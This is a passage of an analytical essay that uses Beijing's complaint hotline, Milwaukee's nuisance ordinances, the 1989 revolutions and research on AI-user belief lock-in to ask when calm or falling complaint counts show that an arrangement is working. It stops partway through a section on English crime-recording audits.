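The overall scores are harder to interpret. In *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance*, the Beijing Municipal Government (2024) cites an official who said the resolution rate had risen from 53% to 97% and satisfaction from 65% to 97.3% in about six years. Li and colleagues say the resolution rate had already reached 97% by the end of 2022. Yet the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025) reports a rise to 96.7% in 2024. These figures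 may cover different periods or use different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

According to the same annual report, there were 24.195 million requests in 2024, up 12.9% from the year before. Such a rise would have looked like a failure under the petition ranking, but here it may mean that more people thought calling was worthwhile. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues found that solving one resident's problem prompts others to call.

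### Gaming the scores

Every month, Beijing's Party secretary names the ten best and ten worst of the city's 343 streets and towns. The Party secretary of one low-ranked street had to explain himself in six interviews within a week. Yet hotline staff told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that many streets and towns were only a few decimal points apart, so luck probably decides some of the places at the bottom. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

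Officials under this pressure learn what earns points. They accept assignments within minutes because speed counts, and departments negotiate to have requests assigned to someone else. The city can change the weights. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it gave speed 40% of the score for pandemic-related requests and satisfaction only 20%, which may not have matched the priorities of a caller who needed a hospital bed.

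Li and colleagues warn that officials may choose quick fixes that close a case within the seven-day deadline without addressing its cause. They cite other research on targets but don't measure how often this happens in Beijing. In a hypothetical case, a crew pumps out a flooded underpass, the resident says she is satisfied, and the underpass floods again in the next storm. She calls again, another crew comes, and the district has two resolved complaints instead of one.

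*Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025) studied online petitions in one district of a large Chinese city, using 861 cases and interviews with officials and petitioners. It found that digital monitoring speeds up processing, but that officials often respond mainly to satisfy their superiors. It distinguishes replies that solve the problem, replies that lead to some action but perhaps no solution, and replies with no action, all of which could count towards a response rate. *技术下乡与基层治理双重回应的生成* (吴, 2023) reports that officials in rural areas deal directly with simple one-off requests but answer vague ones by following procedure.

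An article in People's Daily in July 2026 criticises hotline scoring in China on similar grounds. Some places check whether officials handled each case well but never whether the same problem became rarer. The article calls for assessments to give more weight to prevention, including falls in complaints of the same kind. That would discourage officials from repeatedly pumping out the underpass. But it would also reward them again for a lower count, which they could achieve by deterring callers.

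The number of requests already matters in Beijing, even though it isn't one of the three scores. A daily report to the city's Party committee lists the ten streets and towns with the most requests. After one town made the list, its Party secretary had to meet with the district's discipline inspectors and the departments that manage officials' careers. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues don't report that officials silenced callers as a result, and they leave possible misuse of the system to later research. When a caller accuses a local official, the hotline can withhold the caller's personal information from the district. In ordinary cases, local officials receive the caller's surname and phone number and can find out more if they want to.

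### AI on the hotline

AI's role has grown since Li and colleagues' research. Soon Kueh, in *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability*, describes how cities began adding models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to their hotlines in early 2025. The technology chief of Liaoning's hotline said that sending a case to the right department now takes seconds instead of ten minutes. Kunshan reported that it processes requests in 30% less time. Both figures come from the authorities themselves and measure only speed. Researchers at a Chinese university found that the models were still poor at solving problems, and that only 14 of 36 major cities offered AI services on their hotline websites.

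In 2024 Beijing also began using AI to collect the scores, piloting a robot that phones people back to ask about response, resolution and satisfaction (Beijing Municipal Government, 2024). China Daily reports the same pilot at a centre with 1,710 human operators. A robot could get franker answers, since some people may not like to criticise one official to another. But it could also raise the recorded satisfaction rate if dissatisfied people hang up more often. For example, if 80 of 100 people were satisfied, and 90% of them but only half of the others stayed on the line, the robot would record 72 satisfied people out of 82, or 88%. Neither effect is an observed result of the pilot.

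The city of Yinchuan tried to measure hotline callers' emotions by having staff record how they sounded. According to Sixth Tone's *Chinese City Records, Analyzes Citizens' Emotions*, staff classed 81,124 callers as "mild" and 541 as "out of control". A supervisor took the many mild callers as a sign of satisfaction with the hotline. But staff recorded the tone while people were complaining, before anyone had dealt with the complaints, so it can't show how well the city responded. A frightened or resigned caller may also sound mild.

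### The case for counting complaints

Even so, a government that ignored complaint figures would know less about local abuses. Officials in Beijing can't inspect every drain or land sale, and local officials have reasons to hide problems. Li and colleagues compare citizens' complaints to fire alarms, which cost much less than constant patrols. Before 2019, one local official in Beijing treated the hotline as "background noise" unless a case made headlines.

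Complaints can also reveal problems that no single case would show. Beijing found from its records that residents often complained about broken or missing street lamps, and in 2021 it made this one of the first problems for several departments to tackle together.

This strongly supports collecting and reading complaints, but gives little reason to punish officials when the number is high. The petition ranking gave local officials a reason to withhold information the central government needed. The hotline's scores seem better because officials can benefit from dealing with a complaint. But they work best for problems like rubbish and drains, which local officials can fix without admitting serious wrongdoing. Minzner argues that people with grievances against the government need independent courts and more representative local legislatures. A scoring rule is unlikely to replace these for someone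 whose land an official has stolen.

A fall in complaints can still be good news. In one Beijing district, officials now inspect air conditioners in June so that fewer residents will call about noise in July. If calls fall, the officials could ask some residents who didn't call whether they are sleeping better.

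## Reduced conflict and nuisance ordinances in Milwaukee

Under China's petition ranking, officials silenced complainants themselves. In Milwaukee, Wisconsin, a city ordinance had a similar effect through private landlords, without any official having to intend it. Under the ordinance, the city treats repeated police responses at an address as a sign of conflict and can bill the owner if the trouble continues. Many owners responded by evicting or threatening the person who had called.

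### From a threshold to an eviction

Milwaukee's ordinance, as printed in the City of Milwaukee's *Instruction Sheet Additions to Milwaukee Code of Ordinances Volume 1* (2023), lets the police chief declare a property a nuisance if the police respond to three or more "nuisance activities" there within 30 days. For some offences, including drug dealing, two responses within a year are enough. The 40 listed activities range from arson and robbery to littering, loud noise and truancy. The owner receives a letter describing the incidents and warning that the city may charge the property for future police visits. To avoid the charges, the owner has to "abate" the nuisance, which usually means sending the police a written plan and carrying it out.

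*Unpolicing the Urban Poor* (2013), by the sociologists Matthew Desmond and Nicol Valdez, examined all 503 citations that the Milwaukee police issued under the ordinance in 2008 and 2009. Nearly a third arose from domestic violence, which the city didn't exempt at the time. According to Kroeger and La Mattina's *Nuisance Ordinances and Domestic Violence* (2024), more than 80% of the owners who received one of these citations responded by evicting the tenant or threatening to. Some landlords told tenants not to call 911. Others avoided renting to women they thought likely to be abused, or encouraged them to move out.

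Black neighbourhoods received a disproportionate share of the citations. In his book *Evicted* (2016), Desmond reports that the police cited one in 16 eligible properties in black neighbourhoods and one in 41 in white ones. These rates count only properties that had produced enough calls to be eligible, so a larger number of such properties in black neighbourhoods can't explain the gap. Differences in the kinds of incidents could explain some of it.

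An invented case shows why landlords so often acted against the caller. A woman's former partner kicks in her door three times in June, and she calls the police each time. Her landlord could fit a steel door and a better lock for $900, evict her at the cost of court fees and perhaps a month's rent, or tell her at no cost that she will have to leave if she calls again. The new door might do worst on the city's measure, because if the man comes back in July and hammers on it, she will be safe inside and able to call the police again.

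Everyone in this chain could sincerely oppose domestic violence. The council wanted to save taxpayers' money, the officers counted incidents as the ordinance required, and the landlord was protecting his income. In the earlier model of complaints, an inspector could fine a manager for suppressing them. An inspector would not have caught the suppression in Milwaukee, because it took place in private between a landlord and a tenant. But owners sent their plans to the police, so the department had letters on file proposing to evict people who had called for help.

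Even as a way to save money, counting calls by address rather than by person is odd. If a woman makes two calls from her old flat and two from her new one, they take up as much police time as four calls from a single flat, but neither building reaches the threshold. Evicting her saves the city money only if she stops calling or leaves Milwaukee.

### The case for charging landlords

The problems the ordinance addresses are real. The City of Milwaukee argues that nuisance properties spread blight, discourage investment in a neighbourhood, and use up public services. Its council added that a property with three police responses to nuisances has had more than its fair share of policing, and that the owner should pay for the excess. For example, a family might be unable to sleep because people deal drugs in the hallway of the building next door. If that building's landlord collects the rent and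 ignores every letter, police visits may never solve the family's problem.

Madison, the state capital, has a similar ordinance. The City of Madison's *Chronic Nuisance Premises Ordinance Frequently Asked Questions* describes the ordinance's main target as rented homes whose landlords have failed to respond to the city's attempts to work with them. The ACLU of Ohio argues that such laws can have the opposite effect, because an absentee landlord can stay uninvolved and respond to any citation with an eviction. It mentions a Milwaukee man who lost his home after an argument between his two roommates, although no police report named him.

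If the aim is to make neglectful landlords do their job, a city could measure neglect directly. Inspectors can check whether the hallway light works and the front door locks, and officials know whether an owner has answered their letters. Evicting a tenant improves none of these. An owner could still repair the light and ignore drug dealers, so the city would need to follow up on serious cases. But it would at least penalise something the owner controls.

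If the aim is to save police time, Milwaukee could charge for needless calls. Its list of nuisances already includes excessive false alarms, and a fall in those benefits almost everyone.

A simpler fix would be to count only calls from outside the building. On the City of Milwaukee's *Chronic Nuisance Information* page, the police department advises people reporting a nuisance property to give the address where the problem is, not their own. A neighbour can do that, but someone whose partner is beating her at home can't, because the problem is at her own address. Leaving out calls from residents would remove the penalty for asking for help. But it wouldn't protect her if a neighbour heard her screaming and called for her.

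### What such ordinances did elsewhere

About 2,000 American cities, including 37 of the 40 largest, have nuisance ordinances (Falcone 2025, *Does Third-Party Policing Increase Crime?*). The best evidence on their effects comes from Ohio, where many cities adopted them within a few years of one another. This lets researchers compare changes in cities with an ordinance to changes in cities that didn't yet have one.

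Kroeger and La Mattina (2020), in *Do Nuisance Ordinances Increase Eviction Risk?*, estimate that nuisance ordinances increased eviction filings by about 16% and court-ordered evictions by 14%. Falcone estimates that evictions per person rose by 22% to 23%.

Falcone also finds that burglaries rose by 18% and vehicle thefts by 28%, and that the effect lasted for five years. He thinks some of the people who lost their homes broke into buildings and cars for shelter, which would explain why the increase appeared only in cities without homeless shelters and was larger in autumn and winter. He says the evidence is indirect, because nobody has good figures on homelessness in these cities. The police may also have recorded some trespasses as burglaries. On balance, the policy still seems to have increased disorder, which it was meant to reduce.

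Domestic violence was common in the Ohio cases too, accounting for 20% to 58% of the properties that officials identified as nuisances in four communities, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Local Nuisance Ordinances Disproportionately Impact Renters, Minorities, and Victims of Domestic Violence*. Cities have also counted medical emergencies as nuisances. The Scholars Strategy Network's *How People are Endangered by Ordinances That Punish Property Owners* describes a city that declared a property a nuisance after police went there several times to help a tenant in a mental health crisis. The owner began eviction proceedings a few weeks later.

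Testing whether these laws reduce violence or only the reporting of it requires a measure that landlords can't lower by threatening tenants. In working papers on California, Emily Moss (2019) and Aria Golestani (2021) found that 911 calls fell under nuisance ordinances. Moss also found that more residents of cities with these ordinances reported having been victims. We would expect this combination if the ordinances discouraged people from calling without reducing violence.

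Kroeger and La Mattina, by contrast, found that homicides by partners and former partners fell after a city adopted a nuisance ordinance, mainly in cities with many renters. Their study covered 167 Ohio cities from 2000 to 2016. Police are much less likely to overlook a homicide than to leave an assault unrecorded. The researchers also looked for signs that people at risk had moved away or that police had started classifying killings differently, and found neither. They suggest that the ordinances may have deterred some abusers or broken up some dangerous relationships.

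This is serious evidence against the claim that such ordinances make domestic violence deadlier, although anyone who had read only about Milwaukee would probably have predicted that they do. It doesn't directly contradict the California result. Kroeger and La Mattina point out that most of the ordinances in the two California papers targeted things like litter, noise and parties, while those in Ohio respond to crimes. Partner homicides are also rare, so a few deaths can change the estimate a lot. Recorded non-fatal violence fell too, but the researchers accept that this could be partly because victims reported less.

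Other causes of death matter too. Kroeger and La Mattina cite Bradford (2022), who found that accidental overdose deaths rose in Ohio counties where cities had adopted these ordinances. If people hesitate to call an ambulance because the landlord may find out, the same law could plausibly prevent some killings by partners while increasing overdose deaths.

### The right to call

In a lawsuit against Norristown, Pennsylvania, Lakisha Briggs said she was afraid to call the police about a violent former boyfriend because the town had threatened her landlord's licence. In 2012 he stabbed her in the neck. She begged a neighbour not to call 911, but someone did, and the town then pressed for her eviction. Norristown settled in 2014, and Pennsylvania passed a law that year to protect people who call for help. Wisconsin and several other states also have laws limiting such ordinances, and two of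 the four Ohio communities stopped treating domestic violence as a nuisance.

Milwaukee also changed its ordinance, which now exempts calls that an owner or occupant makes about domestic abuse, sexual assault or stalking. As worded, the exemption wouldn't cover a call like the one Briggs's neighbour made, or a tenant's report of a burglary or a roommate's overdose. Under the Milwaukee Police Department's procedure *Nuisance Premises* (2015, reviewed October 2024), an officer weighs the caller's "level of cooperation" before deciding whether the response to such a call counts, so a tenant can't know before she calls how the officer will judge her.

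Congress went further in 2022. The U.S. Code's *Right to report crime and emergencies from one's home* protects tenants, landlords, guests and others who seek help for themselves or someone else. State and local governments that receive certain federal community development grants may not penalise people for asking for help, or for a crime in which those people were victims or otherwise not at fault. The law specifically bars fines, threats of eviction and designating the property a nuisance. These governments must also report any of their laws that impose such penalties, and either certify that they comply or explain how they will do so within 180 days. The law seems hard to reconcile with a procedure that can count a tenant's own call for help against her building.

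The right was still law in 2026, but some of the federal support for it was weakening. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) shares responsibility for enforcing it with the Attorney General. In January 2026 HUD announced that it planned to rescind its rule on disparate impact (Kelly, 2026, *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*). A policy has a disparate impact when it burdens one group, such as women or black tenants, more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. This makes disparate impact a natural basis for challenging a nuisance ordinance. Courts still recognise such claims, so withdrawing the rule wouldn't end them.

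In July HUD gave notice that it had withdrawn 13 documents, mostly guidance on fair housing. *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) lists among them a legal determination on carrying out the Violence Against Women Act, which contains the right to report. HUD's 2016 guidance on nuisance ordinances isn't on that list. According to the National Housing Law Project's *Nuisance and Crime-Free Ordinances Initiative*, the 2016 guidance warned that cities may fail to distinguish between committing domestic violence and being its victim, and also warned about broad categories such as disturbing the peace. These categories matter because an exemption for domestic violence does little for a woman if the officer writes down "excessive noise".

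### Fewer calls and more peace

The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung distinguished between negative peace, which is the absence of violence, and positive peace, which also requires just relations between people. Martin Luther King had used the same terms in his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail to criticise white moderates who preferred "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to a positive peace that included justice. He told those who accused civil rights protesters of creating tension that the protesters had only brought existing tension into the open.

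Galtung and King mean slightly different things by negative peace, and the difference matters when a woman stops calling the police because she is afraid of eviction. The police see no more tension at her address, but if her partner still beats her, there is no peace of any kind in Galtung's sense. The table compares three invented outcomes after a third call to the police.

| What happens next | Further calls | Violence | Her home |
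|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord threatens to evict her | 0 | Continues | She keeps it |
| The landlord evicts her, and she and her partner separate | 0 | Stops | She sleeps in her car |
| The police arrest her partner and the landlord changes the locks | 0 | Stops | She keeps it |

The city would record the same success each time. The call count doesn't measure whether the violence stopped or who was harmed in stopping it. If Kroeger and La Mattina are right about homicides, some women in Ohio may be alive because an eviction separated them from their partners. That would be a great benefit, but it is negative peace, and the women may have lost their homes when a court order or a new lock could have protected them just as well.

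Positive peace is a demanding standard, and no council can create just relations between men and women by rewriting an ordinance. But a council can ask tenants whether they believe they could call the police without losing their homes. If more tenants came to believe this, calls to the police would probably increase.

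## Stability in Eastern Europe before 1989

Most of the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell within about half a year in 1989. They had kept their countries fairly quiet for about forty years, far longer than the few months for which Milwaukee's ordinance could keep a building quiet. Their collapse suggests that even a long calm can be a misleading sign that people can live with an arrangement, though it is natural to read it that way.

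### What people expected

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) says that the 1989 revolution surprised its leaders, participants, victims and outside observers. According to Shelli Gimelstein's summary of the article (2013), the revolution also undermined a common view that communist rule was more stable than ordinary dictatorship. Uprisings had been rare, and the authorities had quickly crushed those in Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Berlin.

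Pollsters had been asking West Germans since 1951 whether they expected Germany to reunite in the foreseeable future. In 1983, 7% said "absolutely" or "probably" and 60% said no, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*. By 1989, reforms in Poland and the Soviet Union had helped raise the share who expected it from 7% to 23%. Reunification was a bigger change than the fall of a government, so some of the doubters may still have expected upheaval in the East.

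East Germans had no better idea of what was coming. In early 1990 the Allensbach Institute, a polling organisation, asked them whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, and most said they hadn't. People tend to claim in hindsight that they saw something coming, which makes this answer more believable.

Official signs of support were strong almost to the end. In the local elections of May 1989, East German officials reported that 98.85% of voters had approved the ruling party's list of candidates. The secret police visited people who forgot to vote. The encyclopedia article *Wende (GDR)* says that monitors from churches and other groups showed that officials had falsified the figures, and that about 10% of voters had crossed out every name and about 10% of the electorate hadn't voted.

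Even by those figures, about 81% of the electorate voted for the list six months before the Berlin Wall opened. An honest count would have corrected the fraud, but it would still have included everyone who voted for it out of fear.

### Private and public preferences

Kuran's explanation starts from preference falsification, which occurs when the preference a person expresses in front of others (her public preference) differs from the one she would express in a secret ballot (her private preference). People who hated the government but praised it in public misled one another about how many of them there were.

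Kuran presented this model at a conference in March 1988, before the revolutions in Eastern Europe, so he had not built it to fit them. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) applied it to the French Revolution, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79. A CIA study had described Iran as an island of stability 16 months before the Shah fell.

In the model, a person choosing which side to support in public considers how other people will treat her, which depends on how many of them are on each side. She also considers her integrity, since pretending is more unpleasant the further her public position is from her private one. She ignores her own effect on who governs because it is tiny.

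A simplified version makes both parts rise in a straight line. Let *x* be her private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition):

value of supporting the government = share of people supporting it + (1 − *x*)

value of supporting the opposition = share of people supporting it + *x*

Suppose a teacher's private preference is 0.8. If nobody openly supports the opposition, she gets 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 from supporting the government and 0.8 from opposing it, so she keeps quiet. The two values are equal when 20% of people openly support the opposition, and above that she joins them. If the government starts sacking teachers who speak out, and this lowers the value of opposing it by 0.4, she waits until the share passes 40%, even though her private preference is still 0.8.

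The point at which she switches is her threshold, an idea the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had used to explain riots. He defined a threshold as the proportion of a group that a person would have to see join before joining too, and called people with a threshold of zero "instigators".

The integrity part of Kuran's model helps explain why people switch at different times. As the Shah's position weakened, many of his supporters switched to Ayatollah Khomeini, but some kept supporting the Shah at great risk even after he had gone. People who only cared about being on the winning side would have switched sooner.

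### Ten people

The table illustrates the model with ten people. Each person's threshold is the number of people who must already be in open opposition before that person joins. A person with a threshold of 10 never joins, because there are only nine others.

| Society | Thresholds of persons 1 to 10 | Open opponents at first | After person 2's threshold falls by one | After every threshold above zero falls by one |
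|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At first, all three societies have one dissident and nine people who appear loyal. Then a university rejects person 2's daughter because the family goes to church, and person 2 becomes slightly more willing to speak out.

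In society A, person 2 now needs to see only one opponent, so she joins person 1. Two opponents are enough for person 3, three are enough for person 4, and so on up to person 9. Only person 10 still supports the government.

Society B differs from A only in person 3, who needs to see three opponents instead of two. Person 2 still joins, but two opponents aren't enough for anyone else, so the movement stops. An observer who knew all ten thresholds except person 3's could not tell whether the same small event would produce two opponents or nine.

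The thresholds of 10 in society C could mean that most people are content, or that they are too frightened to speak out whatever their neighbours do. So calm doesn't show how satisfied people are or how close a society is to breaking. Another decade of calm may not help much, because A and B would both stay as they were until something changed a threshold.

The table also shows why a revolution doesn't prove that an arrangement had failed everyone who turned against it. When person 9 joins, eight people are already in opposition, and she may be joining mainly because she fears them. Gimelstein's summary describes the same pressure on communist officials who gave in to the opposition. People who had sincerely supported the old government then had a reason to hide it.

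### Can anyone test this?

Thresholds are hard to observe before people act, and people may not know their own. Afterwards, it is easy to explain a revolution by low thresholds or another quiet year by high ones. Later interviews don't reliably reveal what the thresholds were, because people who joined late tend to claim that they had always opposed the government.

Kuran replies that the model predicts this difficulty. If revolutions depend on preferences that people hide, they will keep surprising people. This prediction would fail if somebody regularly forecast revolutions, but it gives the model limited support because revolutions would also be surprising if they depended mostly on accidents, with no preference falsification.

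The sociologist Randall Collins thought that prediction was possible with the right theory and accurate data, and cited his own prediction that the Soviet Union would collapse. He and Kuran could both be partly right, because an analyst may be able to tell that a regime is too weak to last without knowing which event will bring it down.

Soviet policy also explains a great deal. The encyclopedia article *Peaceful revolution* says that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, made the changes possible by giving up military intervention in the region. An essay in The New York Review of Books notes that Poles and Catholics tend to stress the Polish pope's visits, while Germans and Hungarians point to the Hungarian reformers who opened their border. On these accounts, the important question is why people became less afraid in 1989, but the ten-person example takes that change as given.

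If a foreign army stops propping up a government, opposition becomes safer for everyone, so every threshold falls. In the last column of the table, everyone in societies A and B then joins the opposition, even though B had withstood the smaller shock, while nothing changes in C. Soviet policy may therefore explain the timing of the revolutions, and hidden discontent may explain why the change in policy had such an effect. Success in one country could then lower thresholds in the next, which fits Gimelstein's point that each successive revolution took less time.

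### Measuring hidden opinion

Researchers now have ways to measure private opinion without asking anyone to reveal it. In a list experiment, they randomly divide people into two groups and show both the same list, with one sensitive item added for the second group. Everyone says how many items apply to them, but not which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive item applies.

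PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* explains the method with an American example in which respondents counted how many things on a list would make them angry. White respondents might not want to admit that a black family moving in next door would anger them. In the US South, the average count was 1.95 without this item and 2.37 with it, which implies that it would anger 42% of Southern respondents.

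Researchers used the same method in Russia in January 2015 to estimate support for President Putin. People who saw three other politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average, and people who saw the same three plus Putin supported 1.92, according to IStories' *Why the Discussion of Putin's Support Has Lost Its Meaning* (2024). The difference, 0.81, gives an estimate of 81% support for Putin. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2016) reports that the 2015 estimates were about 80%, within ten percentage points of the answers to a direct question, and concludes that his high ratings were largely genuine.

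The researchers tested the list experiment on Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about. Asked directly, 60% said they supported him, but the list experiment gave a figure nine points lower, PONARS Eurasia reports. This error, called artificial deflation, makes a politician look less popular than he is. An error that large could explain nearly all of the gap between the two measures of Putin's support.

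Chance adds a further error. In an invented example where each group has 800 people and their counts typically differ from the average by about one, the estimate has a margin of error of about ten points either way. A direct question to all 1,600 people would have a margin of about two points. Researchers give up this precision to protect people's privacy, which may not be worthwhile unless many people would lie if asked directly.

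Later results are less clear. *A Cautionary Note On Using List Experiments To Measure Popularity* (2023) found that Putin seemed 10 to 20 points less popular in list experiments than in ordinary polls between late 2020 and mid-2022, but warned that artificial deflation probably affected these estimates too. In *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, Chapkovski and Schaub (2022) used a list experiment to study support for the invasion of Ukraine, which was as high as 80% in several polls. They concluded that a significant share of Russians were probably hiding their true views. That seems plausible, since opposing the war openly is dangerous, but artificial deflation could have exaggerated the share.

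Even a perfect list experiment would measure private preferences, not thresholds. Person 3 in society B may dislike the government just as much as person 3 in society A but be slightly more afraid. The experiment could show that both societies had many hidden opponents, but not which society was about to revolt. For judging whether an arrangement works, the number of hidden opponents matters more, because it shows how many people privately can't live with the rules, even if they never rebel.

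### A value specification that nobody contests

A value specification can be stable in a different sense if developers leave a passage alone through several revisions and nobody objects to it. The passage may have lasted because it works, but it may also have lasted because critics gave up, as people do when petitions change nothing, or never found out what it says.

Users may also adapt to the model, which then learns from them. Suppose a specification includes an instruction to discourage people from lending money to relatives. After a few years of such advice, many users see these loans as slightly disreputable. They approve of the instruction in a survey and give higher ratings to answers that warn against lending. The developer trains the next model on those ratings and sees no reason to change the instruction. Meanwhile, someone's brother loses his van, and then his job, because nobody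 would lend him $600 for repairs.

This differs from preference falsification because the users mean what they say, so a list experiment would find no hidden opinions. It is closer to adaptive preferences, except that the users' wants change to fit the advice they receive instead of what they can get.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that feedback of this kind could leave a whole population with a confident false belief. In their mathematical model, one AI system and many users try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user keeps taking her own measurements, which contain random errors, and tells the AI system what she believes. The system combines these beliefs and reports the result back to the users.

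The trouble is that she treats the report as independent evidence, although her own belief went into it. She counts her evidence twice, becomes more confident, and passes the extra confidence back to the system, which spreads it to everyone else. False beliefs become locked in when

number of users × system's trust in each user × each user's trust in the system > 1

A trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means counting it as a tenth of that. With 100 users and a trust of 0.12 on both sides, the product is 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44, so recycled confidence grows by 44% on each round trip while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Chance errors from the early rounds soon outweigh anything people learn later. With a trust of 0.08, the product is 0.64, so recycled confidence shrinks on each round trip and the group eventually finds the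 right answer.

For a value specification, the unknown number could be how well a rule works for the people who live with it. Users would keep having relevant experiences, such as the brother's lost job, but would give them less and less weight.

Having hundreds of millions of users guarantees a product greater than 1 only if the system treats every extra user as extra evidence. If it took an average instead, its trust in each user would be 1 divided by the number of users, and the product would equal each user's trust in the system. Lock-in would then require people to trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. They also accept that fact-checking and other sources of knowledge work against lock-in, and leave open how these forces balance out.

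### Simulations and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents began with opinions from a Reddit forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5, near the middle, to about 0.9 after 200 rounds.

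This shows that the loop can produce convergence among language models, but it is weaker evidence about people. The agents and the authority were all the same model, so they may have drifted towards views that the model already tended to express. They also received no new evidence about the topics, whereas someone who thinks a shrinking population is harmless may change her mind when her village school closes. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include such evidence.

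For evidence from real users, they used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. They sorted the concepts in these conversations into a tree, with similar concepts close together, and measured how widely users' concepts were spread across it. They focused mainly on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches the researchers could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six of their measures declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

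Slow trends, such as a changing mix of users, can't easily explain a sudden change on the day of an update. But a new version can differ in many ways. If it refused more requests for political satire, for example, users would stop asking for satire and their messages would become less varied, even if no one's beliefs had changed. The measure also records what people write about rather than what they think. A user who keeps returning to abortion because she can't make up her mind would look less diverse than one who asks about ten religions for a school essay.

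Qiu and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their evidence early, say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and treat lost diversity as a possible warning sign of lock-in, not as lock-in itself. They recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies are well placed to run. The 2026 experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people talked for three weeks to models that behaved differently, is a step in this direction, but it tested only how a model affects people. Testing the whole loop would also require training new models on what those people went on to say and checking whether their successors' views narrowed further.

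So lock-in is a reason to be careful about inferring anything from stability, but it is not an established explanation of why any passage has lasted. The WildChat data contain no direct evidence about specifications.

### When stability is good evidence

Stability is good evidence when people could easily have left, criticised the arrangement or changed it, and chose not to. In Kuran's model, if nobody treats the teacher differently for her opinions, only integrity affects her choice. With a private preference of 0.8, she speaks out at once, however few others do. So if almost nobody speaks out in such a society, almost nobody privately prefers the opposition.

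East Germans were not free to leave for most of the period, so their calm was weak evidence that they were satisfied. When Hungary opened its border in 1989, many East Germans left through it. Observers learned more about the country from these departures than they could have from another quiet year.

Chatbot users may be able to leave fairly easily if another company's model behaves differently. Leaving is harder if they would lose years of saved conversations, and pointless if every company's model gives the same advice about lending to relatives. The brother who needed $600 can't leave, because he was never a user. Criticism is easy in countries where people can speak freely, but it may achieve nothing because only a developer's staff can change the text.

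Feedback can weaken the evidence even where all these choices are easy to make, because people who have come to share the model's view see no reason to make them. Their satisfaction would be stronger evidence if they had recently tried a real alternative, such as a version of the model that helped them weigh a loan without discouraging it, and still preferred the original.

How long a passage has lasted therefore matters less than whether it has survived serious attempts to revise it. A passage may last five years simply because nobody reopened it. It is better supported if it stayed in place through five revisions and, each time, outsiders could propose alternatives and staff were willing to adopt them. This comes closer to Kitcher's requirement that a moral rule survive further progressive changes, though someone still has to show that the revisions were progressive.

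## Checks that can tell a solved problem from a silenced one

In 2014, inspectors found that police forces in England and Wales were not recording about a fifth of the crimes reported to them. The inspectors kept returning over the next decade, as the gap narrowed. The case shows what outside checks can find and how people adapt to them. Police officers and staff kept these records, so any lesson for AI developers is by analogy.

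### Crimes missing from the records

In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the status of National Statistics, a mark of quality, from police-recorded crime, citing "accumulating evidence" that the underlying data might not be reliable (quoted in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Police crime figures can't be trusted*). The figures remained official statistics but still lacked the mark ten years later, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024).

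Some of the doubt came from a separate measure, the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a sample of people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. Sir Andrew Dilnot, who chaired the authority, told Parliament's Public Administration Select Committee that concern about the gap between the survey and the police figures had grown in recent years. Official reports had also raised the lack of regular audits since 2007–08. *Crime in England and Wales, Year Ending December 2013* (Office for National Statistics, 2014) notes that the survey kept its National Statistics status.

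The police inspectorate, then called HMIC, checked whether officers had recorded a sample of 6,880 reported crimes from all 43 forces. HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014) estimates that forces failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found that 664 were wrong, including more than 200 for rape.

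Several police forces accepted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their recording in the past. But inspectors looked for deliberate manipulation and found little hard evidence of it. They mostly blamed poor supervision and officers who didn't know the rules, so a count of crimes can apparently be badly wrong without much dishonesty.

The survey pointed to a much larger gap for sexual offences, estimating that ten times as many had occurred as appeared in police records, according to Full Fact's *Do a quarter of sexual offences go unrecorded?*. For every 1,000 offences, the police recorded about 100. At HMIC's rate, those 100 came from about 135 reports, so the police failed to record about 35 reported offences, and about 865 were never reported. These figures are rough because the two sources don't cover exactly the same people and offences. An audit of police files could not have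 found the 865, and the survey's total alone could not show how many reports the police had failed to record.

### Why a better system produced a worse number

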